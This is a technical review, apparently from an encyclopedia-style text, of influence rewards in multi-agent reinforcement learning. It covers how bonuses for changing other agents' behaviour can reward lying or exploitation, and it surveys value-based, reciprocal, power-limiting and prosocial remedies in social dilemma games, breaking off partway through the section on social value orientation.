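# Rewarding Agents Only for Influence That Benefits the Agents They Influence

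## What an influence reward pays for

An influence reward, or influence bonus, is extra reward that a learning agent receives for changing another agent's behaviour. Researchers who train several artificial agents together use it to get them to coordinate. The usual bonus is the same whether the change helps or harms the other agent. Several proposals would therefore reward only helpful influence, by tying the bonus to the other agent's gain, by adding concern for other agents' rewards, or by allowing only influence that the other agent is free to refuse.

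### Learning agents and social dilemmas

In reinforcement learning an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, usually in the form of probabilities (left 70 per cent of the time, right 30 per cent). Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the agent's total reward over time, with later reward discounted:

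return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and the discount factor γ is a little below 1, often 0.99. The value of a situation or an action is the return that the agent can expect from it if the agent keeps following its policy.

When several agents share an environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. They also learn at the same time, so a policy that once worked may fail as the other agents change. The reward given by the environment is called the extrinsic reward. Designers often add a bonus to it, for example for exploring unfamiliar places or influencing other agents.

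Agents that learn only from their own extrinsic reward do badly in social dilemmas, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do better if all cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines these dilemmas formally for games with many players. With five players, let C(n) be what a player earns by cooperating when n of the other four cooperate, and D(n) what it earns by defecting. The game is a social dilemma if a player earns more under universal cooperation than under universal defection, C(4) > D(0), or as the lone cooperator, C(4) > C(0), but is still tempted to defect in some cases. The temptation may be greed, where defecting earns more than cooperating when most others cooperate, or fear, where it earns more when few do.

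Two such games, Cleanup and Harvest, recur throughout the work on influence. In both, five agents move around a grid. Each agent sees only a 15-by-15 window around itself and earns a reward of 1 for each apple it collects.

In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water separate from the apple field and slows the growth of apples until none grow. Each episode starts just past that point, so somebody must leave the field and clean the water before anybody can eat. An agent that waits among the apples while others clean does better than the cleaners. In Harvest, the apples are there from the start and grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, but a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent does best in the short run by eating as fast as possible, which eventually ruins the group. Agents can also fine each other with a beam. In the influence experiments, an agent loses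 1 reward when it fires the beam and 50 when the beam hits it.

Hughes and colleagues checked that these games are dilemmas by training agents in altered versions. They prevented some agents from cleaning in Cleanup and from picking apples where apples were sparse in Harvest, and compared what cooperators and defectors earned. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same pattern among human players of Cleanup. The games remain hard for ordinary learners. The benchmark suite *SocialJax* (2025) includes three layouts of Commons Harvest, a later form of Harvest. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents that learn Commons Harvest with plain PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm) each earn almost nothing.

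### How the bonus works

Hughes and colleagues got more cooperation by penalising agents for unequal rewards, but their agents had to see one another's rewards. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2019) wanted a bonus that didn't require this access. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, they rewarded agents for having a causal effect on what other agents do.

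Take two agents: the influencer, who acts first, and the influenced agent, who can take the influencer's action into account. The calculation starts from the influenced agent's policy given what the influencer actually did, p(action | signal), where "signal" stands for any action of the influencer's. It then substitutes counterfactual actions, the ones the influencer could have taken instead, and works out the influenced agent's policy after each, keeping everything else about the situation the same, including the influenced agent's memory of earlier steps. Averaging these policies, with more weight on the actions that the influencer was more likely to take, gives the influenced agent's policy with the influencer's choice averaged out, p(action). The influence is the distance between the two policies:

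influence = Σ p(action | signal) × log₂ [ p(action | signal) / p(action) ]

The sum runs over everything the influenced agent might do. This distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. It is zero when the influencer's choice made no difference, and with a base-2 logarithm its unit is the bit. If there are several influenced agents, the influencer collects the sum over all of them. Its reward at each step is then

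total reward = a × extrinsic reward + b × influence

where the designer chooses the weights a and b.

Averaged over many steps, influence equals the mutual information between the two agents' actions, which is how much one could learn about either agent's action by seeing the other's. Jaques and colleagues expected agents whose actions share more information to coordinate better. They also tried other distance measures in place of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found the choice mattered little.

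This first version makes two simplifications. The training program reads the influenced agent's policy directly from its neural network, and no agent can be both influencer and influenced. Jaques and colleagues dropped both simplifications in later experiments. One experiment rewarded influence through messages, and another had each agent learn a model of the others.

### What the experiments found

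The first experiment compared influencers with two kinds of agent that received no bonus: ordinary agents trained with the learning algorithm A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), and agents that could see one another's actions even at a distance. The second kind was included because the influence set-up also gives agents this extra information, which might help by itself. The information did help, but groups with influencers eventually earned significantly more in both games. Their final collective reward was 190 in Cleanup and 1,073 in Harvest, compared with 89 and 485 for ordinary A3C agents. The earlier inequality-averse agents, who could see each other's rewards, had reached 275 and 750, so agents with the basic influence bonus earned more than them only in Harvest.

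Jaques and colleagues watched recordings of high-scoring groups to find out how this happened. In one Cleanup group, a single agent received the influence bonus. It moved only when it was going after an apple and otherwise stood still, while the others wandered about waiting for apples. Agents that could not see the apple patch could infer from the influencer's movements whether apples had appeared, and they changed course accordingly. This simple code was more or less guaranteed to be accurate, because the influencer moved only to get an apple to eat.

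It is hard to attribute the scores to the bonus alone. They come from the best settings in a random search, with five training runs each, although the advantage persisted across the five best settings. In the best setting for Cleanup, the influenced agent also received a reward for being influenced. That reward gave it a reason to respond to the influencer whether or not responding got it any apples, so the Cleanup result does not isolate the effect of rewarding the influencer. In Harvest, Jaques and colleagues discarded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. The group scores well in such runs because one fewer agent is collecting apples, which also shows how poorly a group total can reflect how each member does. When they weighted the totals by how equally the agents earned, groups with influencers still scored higher.

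Later tests by others were less favourable. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) found influence agents only marginally better than plain PPO agents in Cleanup, and about as good as agents with a bonus for curiosity. In Harvest, there was no substantial difference between influence agents and most of the alternatives. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Heemskerk, 2020), a master's thesis that used PPO without tuning its settings, found no conclusive effect of such bonuses in either game. Neither study is a close replication. Xiang and colleagues made every agent an influencer and trained for at most a million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues took between 20 and 350 million steps just to raise the influence bonus to its full weight. Still, the results suggest that the gains depend a good deal on how the agents are trained.

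Jaques and colleagues also built a simpler test. One agent is trapped in a box. Another can keep eating apples, which never run out, or open the box, which earns it no apples. An ordinary A3C agent opened the box in 0 per cent of complete games once its policy had settled. An agent with the influence bonus opened it in 88 per cent, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward spiked when it did.

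The only powerful thing the influencer could do to the other agent was to free it, so the test could not show whether it was seeking influence or trying to help. If the game had also let the influencer shut a free agent in, doing so would probably have changed that agent's behaviour too, and the formula would have rewarded the change.

### The same bonus for help and harm

For example, an apple worth 10 lies to the left or right of the influenced agent, with equal probability. The agent cannot see it and has time to go only one way, so it earns 5 on average if it guesses. The influencer can see the apple and signals "left" or "right". The influenced agent earns 10 if it follows a true signal and 0 if it follows a false one.

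Suppose the influencer signals left as often as right, and the agent always follows the signal. After the signal "left", the agent goes left with probability 1. Averaged over both signals, it goes left with probability ½. The influence is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½), which is 1 bit. The calculation doesn't use the position of the apple or the influenced agent's reward.

| | Influenced agent earns | Influence |
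|---|---|---|
| No signal, agent guesses | 5 on average | 0 bits |
| True signal, agent follows | 10 | 1 bit |
| False signal, agent follows | 0 | 1 bit |

Only the influencer's own extrinsic reward therefore gives it a reason to choose between the true signal and the false one, and that reward can favour the lie. If the influencer is rewarded for getting the apple itself, sending the other agent the wrong way earns it both the bonus and the apple.

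A useful signal can also earn little or no bonus. If the influencer signals "left" nine times in ten and the agent always follows, each "left" earns only about 0.15 bits and each "right" about 3.3. An influencer that always gave the same signal would earn no bonus, however much the signal helped.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the agent always follows the signal. An agent that kept finding nothing would learn to ignore the signal or go the opposite way, and a lie that nobody follows earns no bonus. How well this protects against lying depends on whether the agent has the time and freedom to learn not to follow.

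Jaques and colleagues acknowledged that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way", and that whether the bonus leads to cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between the two parts of the reward. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, describe the bonus as rewarding an agent's effect on others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets". Researchers have continued to build on the bonus despite this problem. For example, Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, drew on influence-based rewards to get groups of agents to explore.

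### What a restriction has to settle

The paper by Jaques and colleagues ends by briefly suggesting a possible remedy. Agents might develop a form of "empathy" by "simulating how their actions affect another agent's value function". The influencer would still use the counterfactual method, but to estimate how much better or worse off the other agent would be, whereas the original bonus measures only how differently that agent would act. They left this idea for future work and ran no experiment on it.

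Turning the idea into a reward means deciding what counts as a benefit. In the apple example, a true signal leaves the influenced agent 5 better off than guessing would, but 10 better off than a lie would. An influencer rewarded based on the comparison with a lie would get credit for not lying.

Rewarding only beneficial influence also requires measuring the benefit. The original bonus needs only actions, which other agents can see, but a value function is internal to the agent that learned it. An influencer therefore needs either access to that function or its own estimate, which may be wrong.

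The new reward may encourage behaviour that its designer did not intend. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes how a bonus for handing over items in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, can leave some groups of agents stuck passing items back and forth while the cooking makes no progress. An agent given a bonus for making another agent better off might learn to help, or it might learn to create needs so that it can collect the reward for meeting them.

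## Paying only when the influenced agent's value rises

The idea that Jaques and colleagues left untested would make the influence bonus depend on the other agent's expected return.

Extrinsic reward often comes late or rarely, and an agent that learns from nothing else may never discover that it can help. The original influence bonus gives immediate feedback but doesn't distinguish help from harm. A bonus based on the other agent's value does, and it also rewards help whose benefits come later. For example, a trapped agent receives no reward when its door opens, but its expected return rises immediately. Comparing that return with a baseline excludes what the agent would have received anyway, so the influencer gets no credit for the other agent's luck or skill.

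The change also needs few new components, because algorithms such as PPO and A3C already train a second network, the critic, to estimate an agent's value. A program that trains all the agents together can use the influenced agent's critic as easily as its policy, although the critic's estimates contain errors.

### Value influence and three ways to reward it

Let Q(x) be the return that the influenced agent can expect after the influencer takes action x. Then

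value influence = Q(action taken) − Σ p(x) × Q(x)

The sum runs over every action x the influencer could have taken, and p(x) is the probability its policy gives that action. Value influence is therefore the other agent's value given what the influencer did, minus the other agent's average value across the influencer's possible actions, weighted by these probabilities. The original bonus does the same averaging with policies instead of values.

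A designer can build a bonus from this in at least three ways:

- Product: multiply the influence, in bits, by the value influence.
- Gain condition: pay the influence in full if the value influence is positive, and pay nothing otherwise.
- Signed value influence: ignore the bits and pay the value influence itself, whether positive or negative.

In the apple example, suppose the influencer hasn't learned anything yet and signals left or right with equal probability, regardless of where the apple is. An agent that follows the signal earns 5 on average. A true signal raises the agent's value to 10, for a value influence of +5, and a false one lowers it to 0, for a value influence of −5.

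| | Influence | Product | Gain condition | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True signal, agent follows | 1 | +5 | 1 | +5 |
| False signal, agent follows | 1 | −5 | 0 | −5 |
| Any signal, agent ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three bonuses favour the true signal, which the original bonus did not, but an influencer with enough to gain will still lie. Suppose a lie lets the influencer take the apple, worth 10, for itself. With the signed bonus at a weight of 1, lying earns a bonus of −5 instead of the +5 for telling the truth. The influencer gains 10 from the apple and loses 10 in bonus, so it has no reason to prefer either signal. Under the gain condition, an influencer that lies loses only the bonus it would have earned by telling the truth.

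The bonuses differ more when the influencer has more than two options. Suppose there are three boxes, worth 10, 8 and 0, and the other agent always opens the one the influencer points to. So far the influencer has pointed to them 50, 10 and 40 per cent of the time, which gives the other agent 5.8 on average.

| Influencer points to | Influence | Product | Gain condition | Signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
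| Box worth 10 | 1.0 | +4.2 | 1.0 | +4.2 |
| Box worth 8 | 3.3 | +7.3 | 3.3 | +2.2 |
| Empty box | 1.3 | −7.7 | 0 | −5.8 |

The product and the gain condition both reward pointing to the box worth 8 more than pointing to the box worth 10, because the influencer seldom points to the box worth 8 and a rare signal counts as more influence. If the program kept updating the averages, this fault would disappear in this example. Once the influencer stopped pointing to the empty box, the other agent's average would rise above 8, and pointing to the box worth 8 would no longer count as a benefit. With fixed averages, the influencer would keep preferring the box worth 8. Only the signed bonus always ranks actions by how much they help.

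### A single decision

The signed bonus is simpler than it looks. For a single decision, let R(x) be the influencer's own extrinsic return from action x, b the weight on the bonus and B the baseline. The influencer's total is

R(x) + b × [Q(x) − B]

Comparing action x with another action y gives

[R(x) − R(y)] + b × [Q(x) − Q(y)]

The baseline cancels out, so the influencer makes the same choice as if its reward were its own return plus b times the other agent's, with no separate term for influence. In the apple example, the true signal scores 10 more than the lie whether the baseline B is 5, 0 or 100.

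The argument requires B to stay fixed while the influencer compares its options. If B were always the exact average under the influencer's current policy, the signed bonus would average zero for any policy. A random signaller would get +5 half the time and −5 the other half, and an honest one would get 0 every time. Training programs avoid this by treating B as a constant when they adjust the policy.

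The signed bonus is therefore an other-regarding reward written differently. The subtraction can still speed up learning, because it removes variation in the other agent's return that the influencer did not cause.

### Several decisions in a row

Over several steps the baseline changes with the situation. Suppose the influencer needs three steps to open a door, after which the other agent earns 10. The baseline is a policy that takes each step with probability ½, and failing to take a step ends the chance. Ignoring discounting, the other agent's value under this policy is 1.25 at the start, 2.5 after one step, 5 after two and 10 once the door is open. An influencer that takes all three steps collects

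(2.5 − 1.25) + (5 − 2.5) + (10 − 5) = 8.75

This equals 10 − 1.25, the other agent's return minus what it could have expected at the start. The values in between cancel. They cancel in general if the same fixed policy supplies both the baseline and the assumption about what the influencer does next. On average, the bonus at each step is then

r + γV(next situation) − V(current situation)

where r is the influenced agent's reward at that step and V its value under the fixed policy. The discounted bonuses add up to the agent's return minus V at the start, which the influencer cannot change. Under these conditions the signed bonus is equivalent to rewarding the other agent's return over any number of steps.

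The equivalence fails when the value and the baseline are based on different policies. Suppose the value is calculated as if the influencer will keep helping, as it now reliably does, and the baseline as if it will never help. At each of the three steps, the other agent's value is 10 and the baseline is 0, so the influencer receives a total of 30 for a benefit of 10. It would receive 100 if it took ten steps to do the same job, so it has a reason to help more slowly. Real training falls somewhere in between, because the policies keep changing and the critic's estimates lag behind them.

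The product and the gain condition lack this cancellation, even with a consistent baseline. Suppose another agent's value is 10 with a door open and 4 with it closed, and the baseline leaves the door as it is. Closing the door has a value influence of −6 and reopening it has +6, so the signed bonuses sum to zero. Under the gain condition, the influencer is not penalised for closing the door and receives the full influence bonus each time it reopens the door. The product can have the same fault. If closing the door changes the other agent's behaviour by 0.5 bits and reopening it does so by 2 bits, the influencer receives −3 and then +12.

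### Value of Interaction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, trained agents with a signed bonus of this kind to help teams find rewards that no agent could reach alone. They added it to each agent's curiosity bonus, which shrank each time the agent returned to the same place. The signed bonus is based on the Value of Interaction, the average difference between another agent's value and its value with the influencer's position and action averaged out. That value includes both the team's extrinsic reward and the other agent's curiosity bonus, so an influencer can earn a bonus by helping another agent reach unfamiliar places.

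With two agents, the influencer's bonus at each step is

u + γ × [1 − p(next | influenced agent alone) / p(next | both agents)] × V(next situation)

Here u is the influenced agent's curiosity bonus, "next" is its next position, and V is its value there. The first probability depends only on the influenced agent's position and action, while the second also depends on the influencer's. If an agent gets through a door in 10 per cent of attempts on average, but always when the influencer stands on a switch, the bracket is 1 − 0.1 ÷ 1 = 0.9. The influencer then receives nine tenths of the discounted value of being through the door. The bracket is zero if the influencer made no difference and negative if it made the move less likely.

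The training program has access to every agent's position, action and value function, but the trained agents act only on local information. Because the baseline averages out the influencer's position as well as its action, the bonuses are not guaranteed to cancel from step to step as they did in the door example.

In the first test, two agents started in one room of a 30-by-30 maze and earned a reward of 1,000 if both reached the other room within 300 steps. The door between them stayed open only while an agent stood on one of two switches, one in each room. One agent had to hold the door for the other, which then had to do the same from the far side. Teams with the new bonus learned this within 9,000 training updates, as did teams with a purely informational bonus for affecting where the other agent went next. Agents with the original bonus from Jaques and colleagues, plus curiosity, did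 not.

Wang and colleagues also tried adding the other agent's curiosity bonus and discounted future value to the influencer's reward at each step, with no baseline. This failed. A value already includes all expected future reward, so adding it at every step counts the same reward many times. It also credits the influencer with whatever the other agent finds by itself. The failure therefore doesn't contradict the equivalence between the signed bonus and a direct reward. Wang and colleagues proved that the baseline has no effect on training when the bonus covers only immediate reward, so a fairer test of the equivalence used just the other agent's immediate curiosity reward as the bonus. Agents with this bonus learned to get through the door, though more slowly than agents with the full bonus.

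The second test shows most clearly why it helps to reward valuable influence rather than influence alone. A 25-by-25 maze had three rooms behind doors, and only one of them contained a reward. Agents could affect each other at six combinations of switch and door, two of which led to the reward. After 7,400 updates, the informational bonus was still similar at all three doors. The Value of Interaction was noisy at first, but as curiosity wore off it became concentrated on the two useful combinations, and teams trained with it did better. The informational bonus did better in tasks where every interaction was useful. In the first maze, for example, it was concentrated on the switches and door within 100 updates, while the Value of Interaction took up to 2,100.

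Both bonuses also helped in three harder tasks. In the first, two agents earned 1,000 for getting a heavy box to a wall, and the box moved only when both pushed the same way at once. The other methods earned little or nothing. In the second, agents on an island could pick up nine treasures worth 10 each or jointly hunt a beast worth 300 that was too strong for one agent. Agents with either bonus learned to hunt it quickly, and the advantage held in the third task, a larger version with four agents. Wang and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds and published most results as learning curves, so the exact size of the gains is hard to state.

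In all these tasks the agents share one extrinsic reward, so an influencer that helps another agent reach the goal gets the same 1,000, and no agent can gain extrinsic reward by reducing another's. The experiments show that using value can filter out pointless influence, but they don't test whether it restrains an agent that would gain from harming another.

### Influence bonuses from 2025

PIMAEX, by Kölle and colleagues, combines the original bonus with two others:

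bonus = w₁ × influence + w₂ × influence × other agent's reward + w₃ × value influence

The influencer adds this up over all the other agents, and the designer chooses the three weights. The first term is the original bonus, so any positive w₁ still rewards harmful influence. Kölle and colleagues introduced the middle term, which gives the influencer a share of another agent's reward in proportion to its influence on that agent. The last term is signed value influence.

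The middle term resembles the product described earlier but uses the reward itself instead of the change in value. In the apple example, it gives the influencer 10 for a true signal and 0 for a lie, so it doesn't punish the lie. It can also reward influence that doesn't help the other agent. If there is an apple worth 10 on each side, the other agent gets 10 whichever way it goes, and the influencer still gets 10 for choosing the direction. The reward in this term can include a novelty bonus, so an influencer may also be rewarded for sending another agent somewhere new, even if the agent finds nothing there.

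Agents with the PIMAEX reward and a messaging channel did better than agents without them in a game built to test exploration. That comparison alone does not show how much each of the three terms contributed.

Park, Lee and Han (2025), in *Focusing Influence Mechanism for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, reward influence on the environment instead. Their bonus compares how much each feature of the environment changes under the agents' joint action with how much it would change if one agent acted at random. It gives more weight to features that have varied little so far and that the agents have been affecting consistently. In one task, two agents must push either of two boxes to a wall, and neither can move a box far alone. The bonus therefore drew both agents to the same box. Of the methods Park and colleagues compared on this task, only theirs solved it.

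This formula has no term for another agent's benefit. It uses the absolute size of a change, so moving a box towards the wall counts the same as moving it away. The agents have to learn which changes are useful from the shared extrinsic reward, as in the experiments by Wang and colleagues. If the agents' interests conflicted, the bonus would reward two agents for jointly wrecking something a third needed.

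### Agents that return help and harm

Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, used value influence in social dilemmas. They argue that agents with built-in concern for others can limit the harm that they do themselves, but have no means of controlling selfish agents that exploit them. Their agents, the Reciprocators, instead respond in kind. A Reciprocator keeps a running balance of how much another agent has helped it:

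new balance = old balance + other agent's value influence on the Reciprocator − Reciprocator's value influence on the other agent

At each step it receives, in addition to its extrinsic reward,

reciprocal reward = old balance × Reciprocator's value influence on the other agent

Suppose the other agent raises the Reciprocator's value by 3, making the balance 3. If the Reciprocator then raises the other agent's value by 2, it receives a reward of 3 × 2 = 6 and the balance falls to 1. Subtracting the 2 from the balance prevents the Reciprocator from being rewarded indefinitely for returning one favour. If the other agent had instead lowered the Reciprocator's value by 3, the balance would be −3. The Reciprocator would then receive (−3) × (−2) = 6 for lowering the other agent's value by 2, and (−3) × 2 = −6 for raising it by 2.

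The formula therefore rewards retaliation as much as gratitude. Measuring influence by value does not by itself limit the bonus to beneficial influence, because the designer still decides which changes in value to reward.

The first test was the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents repeatedly choose whether to stay silent or confess. Each loses 1 if both stay silent and 2 if both confess. If only one confesses, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. Zhou and colleagues paired a simple learner, which treats the other agent as a fixed part of its surroundings, with several partners. Two of the partners use opponent shaping, choosing actions for their effect on what the other agent learns. LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness) calculates the other agent's next learning step and takes it into account. MFOS (model-free opponent shaping) learns over many complete training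 runs how the other agent's learning responds.

| Simple learner's partner | Partner's average reward | Simple learner's average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Another simple learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| MFOS | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| Reciprocator | −1.03 | −1.06 |

MFOS had a strong influence and used it for its own benefit. An agent can average better than −1 only by sometimes confessing while the other stays silent, so MFOS's score of −0.65 came at the simple learner's expense. The Reciprocator brought both agents close to −1, the score for full cooperation. Against MFOS, it scored slightly worse than its opponent, −1.06 to −0.98.

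The exploited learner's −1.88 is slightly better than the −1.98 it earned with another simple learner. A gain condition that used this pairing as its baseline would have rewarded MFOS for exploiting the learner. But the Reciprocator got a better result for the learner with a bonus that sometimes rewards harm. A threat of punishment may teach the other agent to cooperate and so raise its return in later games, but a value estimate that covers only one game leaves out that benefit. It is unclear how much of the result depends on retaliation, because Zhou and colleagues compared Reciprocators with other learning methods but not with a version that rewards only returned help.

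These scores come from exact calculations of each policy's return. When the agents learned from simulated play, the Reciprocator's cooperation rose and fell. At first it learned to return cooperation and punish confession. As the simple learner became predictable, its cooperation stopped counting as influence, because the averaged baseline already included its habitual behavior. The reciprocal reward faded and the Reciprocator began to exploit the learner. The learner then confessed more often, the reciprocal reward grew again, and cooperation returned.

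In the second game, Coins, two agents collect coins on a grid, and each coin has the colour of one of the agents. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it takes, but loses points when the other agent takes a coin of its colour. The paper gives this penalty as 2 in one place and 1 in another. Only 2 fits its statement that agents that collect coins indiscriminately earn zero on average. Half the coins that such agents take belong to the other agent, so for every two coins an agent takes, it gains 2 points and, on average, loses 2 because the other agent takes one coin of its colour.

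Over eight runs, Reciprocators led simple learners to take more of their own coins, and both agents earned a positive reward. The simple learners still picked up coins at close to the best possible rate, so they had changed which coins they took and not just slowed down. MFOS mostly prevented its partner from learning by reaching the coins first. Two Reciprocators earned about 8 each per 32 steps, while earlier work reported about 2 for LOLA agents that had to learn models of each other.

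Reciprocators see the full state of the game and every agent's actions and rewards. Zhou and colleagues set the weight on the reciprocal reward by hand. Their games include the conflict of interest that Wang and colleagues' tasks lacked, but neither group tested such a game with an influence bonus given only when the influenced agent's value rises.

### Limiting the worst harm

Even an influencer that has always helped may be able to do a lot of damage if it malfunctions or its incentives change. Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, therefore look at the worst that one agent could do to another. Their measure replaces the average in value influence with a minimum:

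power = expected return if everyone follows their policy − expected return if the influencer takes its most harmful action for one step

Each agent's objective is then its task return minus λ times the power that others have over it, summed over all steps, where the designer chooses λ. With more than two agents, Li and Dennis average the power held by the others. The measure is relative, like value influence, so the influencer has zero power if every action it could take would lower the other agent's return by 10.

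The penalty reduces the reward of the agent exposed to harm and leaves the influencer's reward unchanged. In the apple example, an agent that follows an honest influencer earns 10 but would lose all 10 if the influencer lied once. An agent that guesses earns 5 and risks nothing. With the penalty, following is worth 10 − 10λ and guessing is worth 5, so the agent stops listening once λ exceeds ½. The penalty protects the agent by making it give up some helpful influence, but it gives the influencer no new reason to help.

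Li and Dennis prove that every finite game has a set of policies in which each agent best balances return against exposure, given the others' policies. The proof uses a second game in which an adversary occasionally takes over one of an agent's partners for a single step and does as much harm as possible. If the adversary appears with the right probability, the agent has the same incentives as it would under the penalty. One of their two training methods follows the proof and occasionally sabotages a partner's action. The other calculates the power at every step and subtracts it from the reward, which requires a simulator that can return to an earlier moment and try a different action.

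They tested both methods in a version of Overcooked. Two cooks work with different ingredients and can use a shared pot nearby or private pots farther away. They make the most soup, nine pots an episode, when one uses the shared pot, but the other can then spoil a soup by adding the wrong ingredient. If both use their private pots, they make eight. Agents trained only on the task earned a task reward of 104.9, and the power over the two cooks was 217 and 204. Subtracting the power from the reward, with λ at 0.25, lowered the power to 86 and 77 and the task reward to 94.4.

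The trade-off is more attractive when the possible harm is greater. In a second version, mixing ingredients causes an explosion with a penalty of 100,000. Agents trained only on the task earned 104.7, and average power over the two agents was about 140,000 and 242,000, though it varied widely between the five runs. Subtracting the power lowered it to 138 and 132 and again reduced the task reward by about a tenth. The sabotage method left the power high because, with λ at 0.0001, the agents rarely encountered sabotage in training.

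The two cooks share a reward in both versions, so neither has a motive to hinder the other. The proof also covers games with conflicting interests, and Li and Dennis worked through small examples with separate payoffs, but they say they have not run experiments on such games.

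## Adding concern for others' rewards to the influence bonus

A designer can also leave the influence bonus alone and add another term that makes harm costly. This welfare term is an other-regarding reward, meaning that it depends on what other agents receive. In its simplest form,

total reward = own extrinsic reward + k × influence + b × other agent's gain or loss

where the designer chooses the influence weight k and the welfare weight b. Most research on other-regarding rewards leaves out the influence bonus and uses them by themselves to get agents to cooperate in social dilemmas.

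### A price on harm

A separate welfare term can do things that the gain condition cannot. It covers harm that involves no influence. If one agent eats apples that another would have found later, the other agent's behaviour may not change at the time, so a rule based on influence does not count the loss. The welfare term also gives more reward for larger benefits, so helping can be worthwhile even when it greatly reduces the helper's own reward. Because the influence bonus stays in place, two agents still have a reason to start responding to each other before their responses are useful.

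The weakness is that harm now has a price, and the influence bonus may be large enough to cover it. In the apple example, a true signal leaves the influenced agent 5 better off than guessing, a false one leaves it 5 worse off, and either has an influence of 1 bit. Suppose that k is 2 and b is 0.3, and that the true signal costs the influencer 4, perhaps because it has to leave its own apples to point the right way. The influencer's options then score

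- false signal: 2 − 0.3 × 5 = 0.5
- silence: 0
- true signal: 2 + 0.3 × 5 − 4 = −0.5

The influencer does best by lying, even though its reward includes a penalty for the harm. A gain condition would remove the bonus for lying but would not make the true signal worth sending.

| | Influence bonus and welfare term | Gain condition, no welfare term | Gain condition and welfare term |
|---|---|---|---|
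| False signal | +0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| True signal, costing 4 | −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |

In this case, raising the welfare weight b above 0.4 makes the true signal score higher than both silence and the lie. Without the influence bonus, the influencer never gains by lying, but b has to exceed 0.8 before it gives up 4 of its own reward to help. The bonus therefore halves the welfare weight needed for this help, but it makes lying worthwhile if the weight is too low. With both the gain condition and a welfare weight just above 0.4, the influencer helps and is never rewarded for the lie.

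However, no fixed welfare weight rules out every harmful influence. With b at 0.5, an influence of 1 bit earns a bonus of 2, so the influencer still gains overall if the other agent loses less than 4. A rare signal worth 3.3 bits would offset a loss of about 13.

### Sharing another agent's reward

The simplest welfare term is a share of the other agent's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define a prosocial agent's reward as

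(1 − α) × own reward + α × partner's reward

An agent with α = 0 is selfish, one with α = 0.5 gives both rewards equal weight, and one with α = 1 ignores its own reward.

Peysakhovich and Lerer studied the Stag Hunt, in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or forage for mushrooms. In their version, foraging always earns a player 1, hunting together earns each player 2, and hunting alone earns some amount below 1, which they varied. Both players prefer hunting together to foraging together, but each will forage if it doubts that the other will hunt.

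Suppose hunting alone earns −2. A selfish player should hunt only if it thinks the other is more than 75 per cent likely to hunt. For a player with α = 0.5, the outcomes are worth 2 if both hunt, 1 if both forage and −0.5 if only one hunts, whichever one it is. Foraging is no longer safe for this player, because it may leave its partner to hunt alone. It should hunt if it thinks its partner is more than 37.5 per cent likely to do so, so the pair can start with much more doubt about each other and still end up hunting together.

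Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that greater prosociality in either player widens the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting. If just one player's α is high enough, joint hunting becomes the only stable outcome that learning can reach from intermediate beliefs. With the payoffs in their experiment, however, α must equal 1, because at any lower value a player that expects its partner to forage does no better by hunting.

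The experiment used α = 0.5 and a standard learning method that makes rewarded actions more probable. One prosocial agent improved the pair's chances of hunting together almost as much as two did, though it didn't guarantee success. In larger groups, the effect depended on who was connected to whom. When five agents played on a star-shaped network, where one central agent plays with all the others, making the central agent prosocial could greatly improve the outcome. When every agent played with every other, even several prosocial agents sometimes failed to help. The same was true in a game where a project's success depended on the agent who put in the least effort. Peysakhovich and Lerer also report improvements in two-player grid games and an Atari game.

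The Stag Hunt involves less conflict than the lying example because the same stable outcome is best for both players. A prosocial agent can even raise its own long-run reward by giving weight to its partner's. When interests conflict, the weight α on the partner's reward only determines how much loss to the partner the agent will accept for each unit it gains. An agent with α = 0.3 will take 1 for itself as long as its partner loses less than about 2.3. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that an agent with α near 1 may instead hurt itself for too little benefit to its partner. With α at 0.5 or below, the agent accepts a loss only if its partner gains more than it loses.

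Sharing rewards can also produce a large total that goes to only a few agents. Jaques and colleagues trained prosocial agents, separately from their influence agents, in Cleanup and Harvest. Each agent received its own reward plus a weight times the sum of everyone else's, and the best weight in both games was 0.85. These groups earned more in total than groups of ordinary agents, but the rewards were extremely unequal. In Cleanup, Jaques and colleagues found no solution with a collective score above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero.

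This follows from the formula. If a cleaner receives 0.85 for every apple another agent eats, it has little reason to stop cleaning and eat one itself. By this measure, an influencer that persuades another agent to clean forever has done no harm as long as the others' apples make up for the cleaner's loss. A welfare term that adds up several agents' rewards therefore doesn't guarantee that influence benefits the influenced agent.

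### Rewarding a particular division

Other formulas take account of how the agents divide the reward. Social value orientation, a concept from psychology, describes how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle:

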